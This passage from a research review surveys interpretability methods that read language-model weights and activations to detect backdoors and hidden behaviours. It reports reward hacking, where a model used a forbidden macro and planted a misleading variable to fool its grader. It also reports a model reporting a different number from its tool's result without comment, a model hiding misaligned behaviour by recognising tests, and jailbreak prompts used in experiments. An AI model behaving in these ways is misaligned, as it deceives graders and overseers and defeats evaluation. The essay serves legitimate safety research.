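When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They tentatively suggest that this is a harder problem, and compare finding a trigger to finding the input that makes a program print "yes" when it does so only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but working backwards to the right input may be infeasible. To name a topic, the adapter only needs to set off some version of the behaviour.

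That explanation does not settle what the adapter reads, since it receives no weights as input. The altered weights affect the activations as the model processes the question, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works on weights or on activations. This uncertainty matters less to an auditor than whether the answer is right, but it makes the method weak evidence that networks can read weights themselves.

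*Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends this approach to more varied behaviours, including answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. It also uses paired descriptions to train the adapter to prefer the true description of a model to descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

### Language models that take weights as input

Kabra and colleagues' Weight Oracle takes a small transformer's weights as input. It splits each weight matrix into rows, turns each row into one input token for Qwen2.5-3B, and labels it with the matrix it came from. The transformers have one layer and about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings.

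They first trained the oracle to simulate these transformers, using a new one at every training step so that it could not memorise any. An early version had to reproduce a whole MLP block and got stuck at 45% accuracy. Because the block adds its output to its input, a classifier could score 45.1% from that input alone, without the MLP's weights, and the oracle had learned to do the same. It reached 99% only after they reduced its task to multiplying vectors by weight matrices and used ordinary code for everything in between. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that success by a fine-tuned specialist like this one is not evidence that a general language model can reason about weights.

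To audit models, Kabra and colleagues trained an oracle on about 4,400 transformers with deliberate flaws, such as dead neurons or noisy weights, but no backdoors. They then scored unseen models using the oracle's answers to 13 questions, such as whether the weights suggest a shortcut for particular inputs. The AUC was 0.93 on standard backdoors and 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks. The table compares the oracle with their strongest hand-made statistic, which measures the part of attention that carries information between positions.

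| Attack | Hand-made statistic | Weight Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to evade the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The oracle has the advantage of never failing completely. But the same statistic scored only 0.75 on a separate test of standard backdoors, which suggests that the numbers are noisy. One of the training flaws was also close to a backdoor, since it taught the network to link one token to one class wherever the token appeared. To catch 94% of backdoored models, the oracle wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. At those rates, if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than one in twenty flagged models would actually have one.

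For large language models, researchers have mostly turned to LoRA updates, which are far smaller than the full weights. These updates have their own symmetry. Each is a product $BA$, and for any invertible matrix $R$, the factors $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ give the same product. With rank 1, for example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the update unchanged. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) presents interpreters that are invariant to this symmetry. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) instead convert each update to a standard form before the interpreter receives it, and use that form to predict what an adapter does and how well it performs.

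A crude reading of the same weights can be misleading. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examined adapters by passing their strongest directions through the language model's output layer to see which words scored highest. Most command words from a text-based household game ranked at the top somewhere in every adapter, so these words did not distinguish one adapter from another.

*LoRAcles* trains language models to take LoRA weights as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers fine-tune many adapters on small sets of documents, then train the interpreter to answer questions about each adapter's documents, so the training labels take almost no extra work to produce. The project reports the best results so far on AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours.

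The model card for *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* lists a peak score of 48.2% there, counting a model as solved if any of six answers matches. The first version scored 0%. Its input vectors differed in length by up to 32 times depending on the adapter's rank, and it never learned to use them. According to the card, describing the hidden behaviours more loosely inflates scores by 1.3 to 2.5 times, so results from different graders are hard to compare.

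### Size, training examples and unfamiliar networks

Kabra and colleagues expect their method to become impractical beyond a few million weights. Splitting an eight-billion-parameter model into tokens of 4,096 weights each would produce about two million tokens. Equivariant layers have few coefficients, but their intermediate results are at least as large as the network they read, which Zhou and colleagues name as an obstacle to scaling. For fine-tuning, an interpreter can avoid the problem by reading the LoRA update. Another *LoRAcle*, which reads adapters for a 30-billion-parameter model, takes 5,376 vectors as input, according to its model card. Nothing comparable exists yet for everything a model learned in its original training.

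Training examples also take a lot of compute to produce, because each one is itself a fine-tuned model. A reader of Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle announcement asked why oracles seem to generalise better than Goel and colleagues' adapters, and this compute requirement is a likely reason. Goel and colleagues blame their small, narrow training set for the adapters' failure to carry over between topics and news stories. The *LoRAcles* method makes labels easy to produce, but it still has to train an adapter for every example.

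These methods have been tested least on how well they generalise to other kinds of network. Goel and colleagues' adapter learned from rank-1 updates and still worked on higher-rank ones. On models whose every weight had changed, it did well for Gemma3-4B and noticeably worse for Qwen3-4B. The adapter also works only on versions of the base model it was trained with. Graph methods can take a network of any shape as input, but they may not read it accurately. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that backdoors are easier to detect in networks with little spare capacity, where there is less room to hide them. High scores on networks of a few thousand weights may therefore overstate how well the same methods would work on a large language model.

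## Whether quality rises with training compute

Activation decoders are a better place to look for improvement with scale than interpreters that read weights, because they can learn from any text, while a weight reader needs a whole trained network for every training example. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* cites the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that can use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* argues that oversight by human labellers and human-run experiments does not scale.

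Large language models set the standard for showing that quality rises with training compute. As developers raised compute by many orders of magnitude, training loss fell predictably and scores on other tests rose. For interpreters, the evidence has to be a score other than training loss, because a decoder can get better at predicting neighbouring words without getting better at describing the subject model. That score has to keep rising over several orders of magnitude of compute while the training recipe stays roughly the same. If every gain needs a researcher to design a better dataset, part of the improvement comes from human effort.

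### More data for the decoder

Karvonen and colleagues say that training activation oracles at larger scale "could yield predictable improvements". They compared four versions of each oracle: untrained, trained on the LatentQA questions, trained on those plus the yes-or-no questions, and trained on the full mixture, which adds neighbouring text. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve pairings of subject model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. But each step added both examples and a new kind of task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

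To separate the two, they trained three oracles for Qwen3-8B:

| Training data | Examples | Share of neighbouring text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentQA and yes-or-no questions | 400,000 | None | Baseline |
| All three kinds, cut to the same size | 400,000 | 60% | Better than the baseline on most measures |
| All three kinds | 1,000,000 | 60% | Best overall |

Variety therefore helped even when it left the oracle with less than half as many question-and-answer examples. Quantity also helped, but this experiment increased it only 2.5-fold, and on only one subject model. The benefit was also much larger on Qwen3-8B's PersonaQA and Taboo tests than on the secret-keeping Gemma and Llama models, where LatentQA data alone already worked fairly well.

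*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports better answers as its training set grew from 200,000 to 951,000 questions, though the larger sets were also more varied. The paper compares decoders of different sizes on Llama's activations. The score for similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.323 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.388 with 14 billion, although going from 4 to 8 billion improved the validation loss without raising it.

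The clearest curves come from Huang and colleagues, who trained predictive concept decoders on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. The decoder's loss fell steadily with more tokens. Its concepts also became easier to describe and covered more user attributes, but both measures began to level off past 100 million tokens. To train on this many tokens, the researchers first had to add a loss term that pushes dormant concepts towards the current activations, because nearly a third of the concepts had stopped activating in an earlier run of 72 million tokens.

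Huang and colleagues looked for the cause of the plateau by training SAEs on the same text. SAEs trained to reconstruct activations with 50 active features kept improving and overtook the concept decoder, while SAEs trained to preserve the subject model's predictions levelled off as the decoder had. The researchers suggest that a prediction objective may be too easy and soon stop providing a useful signal. If so, more data of the same kind would not help much.

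Their tests on unusual behaviour are more encouraging. They gave the subject model jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, and asked the decoder what the subject model was thinking about. Decoders trained on more text mentioned the dangerous request more often, though for the most complicated attack they began to do so only after around 72 million tokens of training.

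Part of this gain may come from the decoder's design, which lets through only 16 concepts per token. With that limit removed at test time, accuracy on user attributes had already levelled off at 18 million tokens. Some of the later improvement was probably the encoder learning to fit information already in the activations into 16 concepts. On a test of secret hints, however, every version improved with more data, including the one without the limit.

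SAE research gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from new data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, fixed the total amount of training and varied how many different activations it used. Quality rose quickly with the number of different activations and then plateaued, after which replaying stored activations worked nearly as well as collecting fresh ones. Interpreters that write text may need more variety than SAEs do, but the result shows that a model can have less left to learn from its training tokens than their number suggests.

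### More training steps for NLAs

The most regular curve belongs to NLAs. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, each doubling of the number of training steps $n$ raises FVE by roughly the same amount, $b$:

$$\text{FVE}(n) \approx a + b \log_2 n$$

Each further gain of the same size therefore takes twice as many additional steps as the one before. If a run ends at an FVE of 0.71 and each doubling of steps adds 0.05, reaching 0.81 would take four times as many steps as the original run. The line must also flatten eventually, because FVE cannot exceed 1.

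This is regular progress on the training objective, but a high FVE is surprisingly easy to get without describing the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text and no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations reached about 0.8, and its explanations copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the ordinary NLA.

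Bazzani and Mossing also tracked separate tests over 12 training runs, covering four recipes with three random seeds each. In the first 100 steps every score improved dramatically. Over the remaining 400 steps the reconstruction reward went on rising, but the tests diverged:

| Test of the explanations | After step 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Revealing a Taboo model's secret word | Keeps improving for most of training |
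| Naming a concept injected into the activations | Keeps improving for most of training |
| Telling whether a misleading hint caused an error | Flat |
| Revealing the age of a blog's author | Flat |
| Naming the technique behind a maths answer | Declines |
| Revealing the historical period of a book | Declines |

More compute should help with the first two tests, where the objective seems to reward reporting the information and the verbalizer is still learning to do so. It would not help if the activation lacks the information, which Bazzani and Mossing suspect is the case for the hints and perhaps for the author's age. Training did not reduce confabulation either.

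### Starting an oracle from an NLA

A verbalizer is trained to turn activations into text, so it might make a good starting point for an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each copy on the LatentQA questions. If reconstruction teaches a general skill of reading activations, copies from later in training should become better oracles.

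All four checkpoints beat an oracle fine-tuned from plain Opus 4.6 on the same questions, so practice at describing activations carries over. But scores did not rise steadily with more reinforcement learning. The checkpoint saved right after the warm start, before any reconstruction training, sometimes beat the later ones.

PastLens, a method that needs fewer resources, was often competitive. It trains a model to write out up to 50 of the tokens that preceded a given activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied this pretraining from 16,000 to 3 million sequences, a factor of nearly 190 and the widest range in any of these experiments. On a test about hints, the oracles pretrained on 2 and 3 million sequences tried to reproduce the earlier tokens instead of answering the question. Fine-tuning on questions had apparently failed to override a tendency that the extra pretraining had strengthened.

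The experiment may understate how well NLAs can work as oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* criticises the LatentQA questions because their answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations, which may encourage an oracle to guess. It predicts that NLAs would make better oracles with better questions. Nobody has published that comparison for Opus 4.6.

### Better scores at a fixed budget

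The same paper introduces AObench, a set of eleven tests that an ideal oracle should pass and that should be hard to pass by recovering the input text. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Others require it to predict the answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or to detect that the model is about to change its mind.

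The researchers trained every version on 50 million tokens, slightly fewer than Karvonen and colleagues used. The original recipe scored 0.244, where 0 is chance. Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the score to 0.310, and replacing only the web text with the subject model's own text raised it to 0.274. Taking activations from a layer at 62% of the model's depth instead of the halfway layer added about 0.025, and using five neighbouring layers added about 0.05. The complete recipe, which also doubled the strength of the injected activation, scored 0.435.

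The researchers call this gain in capability marginal, and none of it came from more compute. They also warn that the loss on predicting neighbouring words follows "a very strong scaling law" that may reflect only surface statistics of text. When a new training task helped, most of the benefit was visible after a tenth of the training run. They still expect longer training to raise absolute scores, but think the largest gains would come from a better task that needs no labels.

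By contrast, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that interpretability improved over three orders of magnitude of compute, but it studies language models designed to be interpretable, not networks that read other models.

### A rival that needs no training

If an interpreter mainly learns which texts go with which activations, an agent could look up the texts instead. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, call a trained interpreter a "lossy database" and built a lossless one for comparison. They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma 2 9B and stored 26 million activations, each with the words around it.

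Their system, HARP, is an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model. It receives an activation but not the text that produced it, and works in a loop:

1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the target and reads their surrounding text.
2. It guesses a shared theme, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme into one direction, often after subtracting the average of some that do not fit.
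4. It removes that direction from the target and searches again with what is left.

If the second search no longer returns texts about music, the agent accepts the theme and looks for the next one. The result is a list of concepts with a direction for each, which a researcher can check independently.

HARP beat both a released activation oracle and a large SAE at finding the main concepts in a passage, detecting a named concept, steering, and eliciting secrets from fine-tuned models. In the detection task, its AUC was 0.10 higher than the oracle's on examples that were close to the concept but did not contain it. When asked for five different concepts, 24 to 31% of the oracle's answers duplicated an earlier one, compared with roughly 10% or less of HARP's.

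The concept-finding test suited HARP because the researchers averaged the activations over a whole passage, whereas the oracle had trained on individual activations. HARP did poorly at first on summaries of bills in Congress because its database held few legal documents, and the researchers fixed this by adding some. They reasonably present the ease of this fix as an advantage over retraining, but they made no similar fix for the oracle. Retrieval is also limited to describing an activation by its resemblance to stored texts.

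Even so, the result is a useful baseline, because more training is worthwhile only if it lets an interpreter find something that a search through the same data could not. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that current methods have not been shown to do this. General-purpose models are also improving without interpretability training. Qwen3-8B judged a writer's native language and a book's period more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so well from the text alone that the explanations could add less.

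### Compute for training and reading

Training interpreter networks takes little compute compared with training the subject models. The H100 and H200 are Nvidia data-centre chips, and the H200 has more memory.

| Interpreter | Subject model | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100-hours |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 H200-hours |
| NLA, from FVE 0.38 to 0.71 | Gemma-3-27B | 576 H100-hours |

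The NLA figure comes from 16 chips running for a day and a half and excludes the supervised warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the full procedure may be too expensive for the largest models because it trains two full-sized networks together.

Auditors can save resources by reusing an interpreter, since training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would take more resources than the audit itself, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a 4-billion-parameter decoder needed 14.3 GPU-hours for one pass through both training stages, compared with 33.6 when a 12-billion-parameter model read its own activations. Continuing to train the decoder on fact questions alone lowered its score on its old tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on old and new questions together avoided the loss but required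 going through the old data again.

Running an NLA is a bigger obstacle than training it. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, and think SAEs or probes may be better suited to monitoring a whole training run. To measure evaluation awareness, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, which still takes about 25,000 tokens of explanation per transcript.

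Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of explanations needed by averaging the activations in a window and explaining the average. With windows of 64 tokens, the 10,000-token transcript would need 157 explanations, or about 78,000 tokens. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. Taboo explanations mention the secret word mostly at the start of the model's reply, so wider windows diluted it and recovered it less often. When a tool was broken and Qwen3-8B invented the missing result, any activation in the invented passage was about equally likely to reveal the fabrication, so detection improved as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the passage. Training the NLA partly on averaged activations recovered some of what wide windows lose.

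### Where people still do the work

Some of the training recipe already transfers between models without new human effort. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the published training procedure unchanged to train an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B, a model Karvonen and colleagues had not covered. The new oracle scored between 84% and 93% on three classification tasks absent from its training, where guessing would score 50%.

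People still improve the recipe by hand. The biggest single gain on AObench came from a dataset of questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but people had to diagnose what was wrong with the old questions and specify the new ones. People also choose the layer, the injection strength and the prompt wording. Doubling the injection strength raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%.

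Automated judges have not replaced human checking. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the researchers tried to improve their oracle with reinforcement learning, using a language model to grade its answers for specificity, insight and obvious errors. Some scores rose and others fell, and the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric. The researchers advise reading the training data, the oracle's outputs and the evaluation transcripts by hand.

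Bazzani and Mossing's judge made NLA explanations more accurate, but it only had to check claims against a text. To test a claim about the subject model's own reasoning, someone still has to design an intervention that could prove it wrong, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the reward for even numbers. A larger interpreter produces more claims to test but doesn't reduce the work each test takes.

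## Whether trained decoders give mechanistic understanding or only predictions

Even a decoder accurate enough that nobody had to test each of its claims might not help people understand the subject model better. Mechanistic understanding of a network means being able to name its parts, say how they combine, and predict what happens when one changes.

The small network from the section on weights, which computes $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, shows the difference between understanding a mechanism and predicting an output. One hidden unit is active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the two. Anyone who knows this can work out, without running the network, that changing the 3 to a 5 would raise $f(-4)$ from 12 to 20 and leave $f(4)$ at 8. An interpreter might correctly predict from the activations for $-4$ that the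 output will be 12, but that prediction doesn't help anyone work out the effect of the change.

Researchers often use "mechanistic" more loosely. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and their survey covers activation decoders. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that the term has drifted from causal analysis to almost any work with a model's internals. It defines the term more strictly, requiring a "parsimonious and faithful explanation" of structure and computation, but still discusses decoders among the field's methods.

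### The opaque-predictor argument

An activation oracle is a network with billions of parameters whose inner workings nobody understands. When it receives the activation at the end of the suitcase complaint, it answers that the user is angry but doesn't show how it reached that answer. The answer describes what one activation contains, but doesn't explain how earlier layers produced it or how later layers use it. The answer could also be wrong, so a researcher has to confirm it by another method. If that method can settle the question on its own, the decoder may have added little.

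Some researchers who build decoders acknowledge that these tools provide limited mechanistic understanding. Karvonen and colleagues describe activation oracles as "black-box interpretability" and say that users give up the ability to examine mechanisms and build cumulative understanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the NLA verbalizer "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". They add that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the verbalizer might describe structure that isn't there.

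I think the decoder's opacity matters less than it might seem to, because people can rely on an instrument they can't explain if they have tested it on similar cases with known answers. But auditors want to find hidden goals in production models, where nobody has known answers, and success on Taboo words is weak evidence that a decoder can find such goals. Researchers can also examine the decoder itself. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used a probe to find a secret word that an oracle had learned not to write, but the researchers already knew which word to look for.

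Current decoders report only the content of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs give no insight into the geometry of representations, how they combine across layers, or which algorithms a model implements. This limit comes partly from training, since Belinda Li and colleagues trained interpreters to predict the result of replacing a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that future systems could also identify which earlier tokens shaped a representation and predict what a steering vector would do, without an experiment. Such a system could predict the effects of changes without explaining how the parts combine. Current decoders also fall short as predictors, since they did not help a strong language model predict the effects of editing a prompt.

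### Probes and sparse autoencoders also need interpretation

A linear probe is much easier to inspect than an interpreter network. Its score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so anyone can calculate how much each number contributed, and the probe can do little inference of its own. But it can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

Take the four activations from the section on reconstruction: right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ and down $(0,-1)$. A linear probe computes

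$$s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + b$$

The scores for right and left are $b + w_1$ and $b - w_1$, which average $b$, as do the scores for up and down. The two horizontal activations can't both score higher than the two vertical ones, so no linear probe can separate horizontal activations from vertical ones. A decoder with nonlinear layers could easily learn to do this, but the same flexibility lets it compute things that the subject model never computed.

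Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do name parts, but the names can be wrong. Dingeto cites earlier causal tests that found high error rates in written descriptions of single neurons, and descriptions of SAE features can be wrong in the same way. Reconstruction quality doesn't show how useful the features are, either. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, and found it hard to say what a lower but non-zero error was worth. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, which is also the main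 argument for NLAs.

Other methods therefore need independent confirmation too, but decoders are harder to inspect than SAEs. A researcher who doubts an SAE feature can look at the texts that activate it and the direction that defines it, whereas a verbalizer's sentence has no comparable intermediate step to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and the SAE features active at the same point, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the explanations often made more specific claims than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history can't confirm that a text mentions a particular king.

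### The tool that returned 492

A decoder can suggest a hypothesis for a mechanistic tool to check, as it did in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had shown that Opus sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. In one case, a rigged calculation tool returned 492, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The system prompt had told the model that users couldn't see tool outputs, for security reasons, but that it should report results accurately.

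Opus might have trusted its own arithmetic or intended to mislead the user about the tool. The NLA explanations pointed to its own arithmetic, and mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

Their attribution graph of SAE features supported this account of the arithmetic. Besides the feature for numbers ending in 91, the graph contained one for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, the first more strongly.

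The attribution graph is much closer to mechanistic understanding. It identifies parts and shows how they compete, and it implies that suppressing the "ends in 91" feature should make Opus report 492. Attribution graphs estimate effects from gradients, so actually suppressing the feature would be a stronger test. The graph supports only the account of where the number came from, and the conclusion about deception still depends on where the NLA explanations mentioned it.

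Sometimes the mechanistic check is missing. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, researchers looked at a training task that forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable called `No_macro_used=True`. NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead the task's grader. Anyone reading the code can see that the variable is false, but the evidence for the motive comes from the explanations. The follow-up experiment, in which a prompt rewarded even numbers, tested a different model, Opus 4.6, on a toy task.

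### Predictive concept decoders

Huang and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, designed the predictive concept decoder (PCD) so that people could inspect part of what lies between the activation and the answer. A PCD has an encoder, which reduces each activation to a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which answers questions using only that list. The encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

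Here $a$ is an activation from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Multiplying $a$ by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row for each of 32,768 concepts, and adding the constants $b$ gives each concept a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ then converts the remaining scores into a vector that the decoder, a copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter, receives at its first layer.

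Suppose there were only four concepts and the encoder kept two. If an activation scored 3.1 for explosives, 2.4 for violence, 0.3 for cooking and −0.5 for sport, the decoder would receive 3.1 times the explosives vector plus 2.4 times the violence vector, so it couldn't use the cooking or sport scores.

The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick out concepts that help with many different questions. This also means a leading question can't affect which concepts it picks. Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together on web text, then freeze the encoder and train only the decoder on questions about the user. An automated pipeline writes a description of each concept.

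Huang and colleagues left two user attributes, gender and age, out of training. On these attributes, PCDs trained on at least 36 million tokens did about as well as a decoder that received the full activations. Performance was poor when they used a ready-made SAE as the encoder, so the concepts have to develop together with the decoder.

They also tested whether a PCD could reveal things that Llama wouldn't report when asked. In one test, a user asked for a very large prime number and included a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation, whereas PCDs revealed the hint far more often. In another test, the prompt hid a dangerous request inside a story about a dream. The PCD mentioned the dangerous subject half the time, and every other method did so less than 30% of the time. Both results show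 that the decoder can reveal more than Llama does. They don't show that it found anything beyond the input, because the hint and the dangerous request were in the prompt, where a stronger model could read them.

A third test avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues gave Llama the message "Hi." and added a vector for a concept such as oceans to its activations. The PCD named the concept much more often than either Llama or a decoder trained without the bottleneck, although it had never been trained on altered activations. The message didn't mention the concept, so the information must have come from the activations.

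The list of concepts also lets researchers examine a surprising answer from the decoder. In one experiment, Llama refused all 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts was described as including legal contexts and circumstances of responsibility.

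They treat this agreement as independent evidence, since the descriptions came from a separate process. I find it only mildly persuasive. The decoder's answer depends on those same concepts, and the question hints at self-interest. Requests about crimes could also activate legal concepts regardless of why the model refuses. The description also covers full stops and references to future events. Counting how often the concept is active on harmless requests would be a useful check.

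The other example has better support. Llama often states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons mentioned times and dates. Date concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Some of the same researchers had previously found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. Because that experiment changed Llama itself, it shows that the dates mattered to Llama's answer as well as to the decoder's.

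| Tool | Parts it names | How it gets from the activation to those parts | How the parts combine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | One property chosen in advance | A weighted sum | Not shown |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features, described afterwards | A weighted sum and a cut-off | Not shown |
| Attribution graph | SAE features | A weighted sum and a cut-off | Estimated effects on one output |
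| Activation oracle or NLA | Whatever the text mentions | A whole language model | Only what the text asserts |
| Predictive concept decoder | 16 concepts per token, described afterwards | A weighted sum and a cut-off | Only what the decoder's answer asserts |

A PCD can therefore be inspected for about half of the route from activation to answer, because a whole language model still turns the concepts into the answer. The concepts' descriptions also need interpreting. In an example where Llama assumed the user was male, the relevant concepts were described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Huang and colleagues say that they use linear concepts because these give people a compact summary, not because they are the "true" structure of the network. An SAE trained on the same text was better at surfacing features directly related to the added concepts, so it may give a better list of parts.

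Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a system which reliably succeeds at such tasks must have learned something true about the subject model. That holds only if the task can't be solved from the text alone, and even then the system has the understanding, not its users. Another of their proposals would give users more of that understanding. They suggest training an agent to switch off the neurons responsible for a described behaviour, rewarding it when that behaviour changes and penalising it when unrelated behaviours change. The agent would produce a set of neurons that anyone could test.

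### Information that may not fit into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that activations contain information that no decoder could put into words. Their example is a model with a backdoor, which may be unable to state its trigger even though mechanistic tools can detect it. They call this concern speculative and say it did not seem to hinder their audits.

A decoder can also leave something out for more ordinary reasons. Chalnev's decoder never wrote the exact answer to a multiplication, although a number is easy to write down and a probe could recover the first digit. Better training might fix that, but it might not help with a trigger that consists of a weighted combination of several hundred slight directions passing some threshold. The only accurate description would be the list of weights, which wouldn't fit into an NLA's 500 tokens. A probe could represent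 the same trigger exactly, but training it would require examples of triggered inputs.

A three-digit code is easy to express, so difficulty expressing the answer does not explain why Goel and colleagues' adapters failed to recover trigger codes.

Researchers could look for inexpressible information in what an NLA's reconstruction leaves out. The Claude NLAs leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. Researchers could replace the real activation with the rebuilt one and check whether a known backdoor still works. If it stops working, the description has lost something the backdoor depends on, and a probe could look for it in the difference between the two vectors. The missing part might still be expressible, since the verbalizer may never have been rewarded for mentioning it. PCDs offer a different clue, because the encoder can pass on a direction that nobody has managed to describe. A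 concept that is active whenever a model misbehaves and has no sensible description would be worth investigating.

### Whether safety work needs mechanisms

The builders of decoders agree that their tools are not mechanistic, so the main dispute is over how much that matters. Google DeepMind's team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda and colleagues say it still seems far out of reach, and that their team now chooses problems by their importance for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", testable stand-ins for the real problem. They recommend trying the simplest method first, and they found no "inherent rigour that comes from working with internals". By this standard, a decoder isn't disqualified for being opaque, but it gets no extra credit for reading activations. Nanda and one of those colleagues, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, later co-wrote *Current activation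 oracles are hard to use*, which judged oracles by their performance on useful tasks and reported largely negative results.

The main example from Nanda and colleagues involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so have caused some of it, though they doubt this. A mechanistic account of what the vector does would help rule out that possibility.

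Critics of the post replied that important discoveries often come from curiosity, without a measurable goal. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and want part of the field to keep doing basic science. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that measuring interpretability against black-box baselines drives out work that produces understanding. It argues that NLAs fail because nobody can trace an explanation to part of an activation and because the verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Both complaints are accurate, but "fail" is too strong, because NLAs raised an auditor's success rate from under 3% to at least 12%.

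Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on decomposing models fully into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. This makes tools that read activations more valuable, but also makes their errors more harmful, because the text provides less evidence to check them against.

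In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons and circuits are already legible, so researchers can study them directly instead of training a second model to untangle them. The evidence includes InceptionV1, an image classifier in which early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons there are easy to interpret. If this also holds for most neurons in large language models, as Cammarata believes, there is less reason to settle for opaque decoders. Researchers would still have to work out how billions of connections combine those neurons.

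Transluce's plans since the PCD work rely more on testing than on transparency. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model on a large collection of experiments on a subject model, then on oversight tasks with verifiable answers. For instance, if a user asks whether the subject model deliberately underperforms, the system should turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it. Users could then examine the data without understanding the system that found it. This approach suits behaviours that people can trigger and observe. It is harder to see what data would settle another of Steinhardt's questions, whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to.
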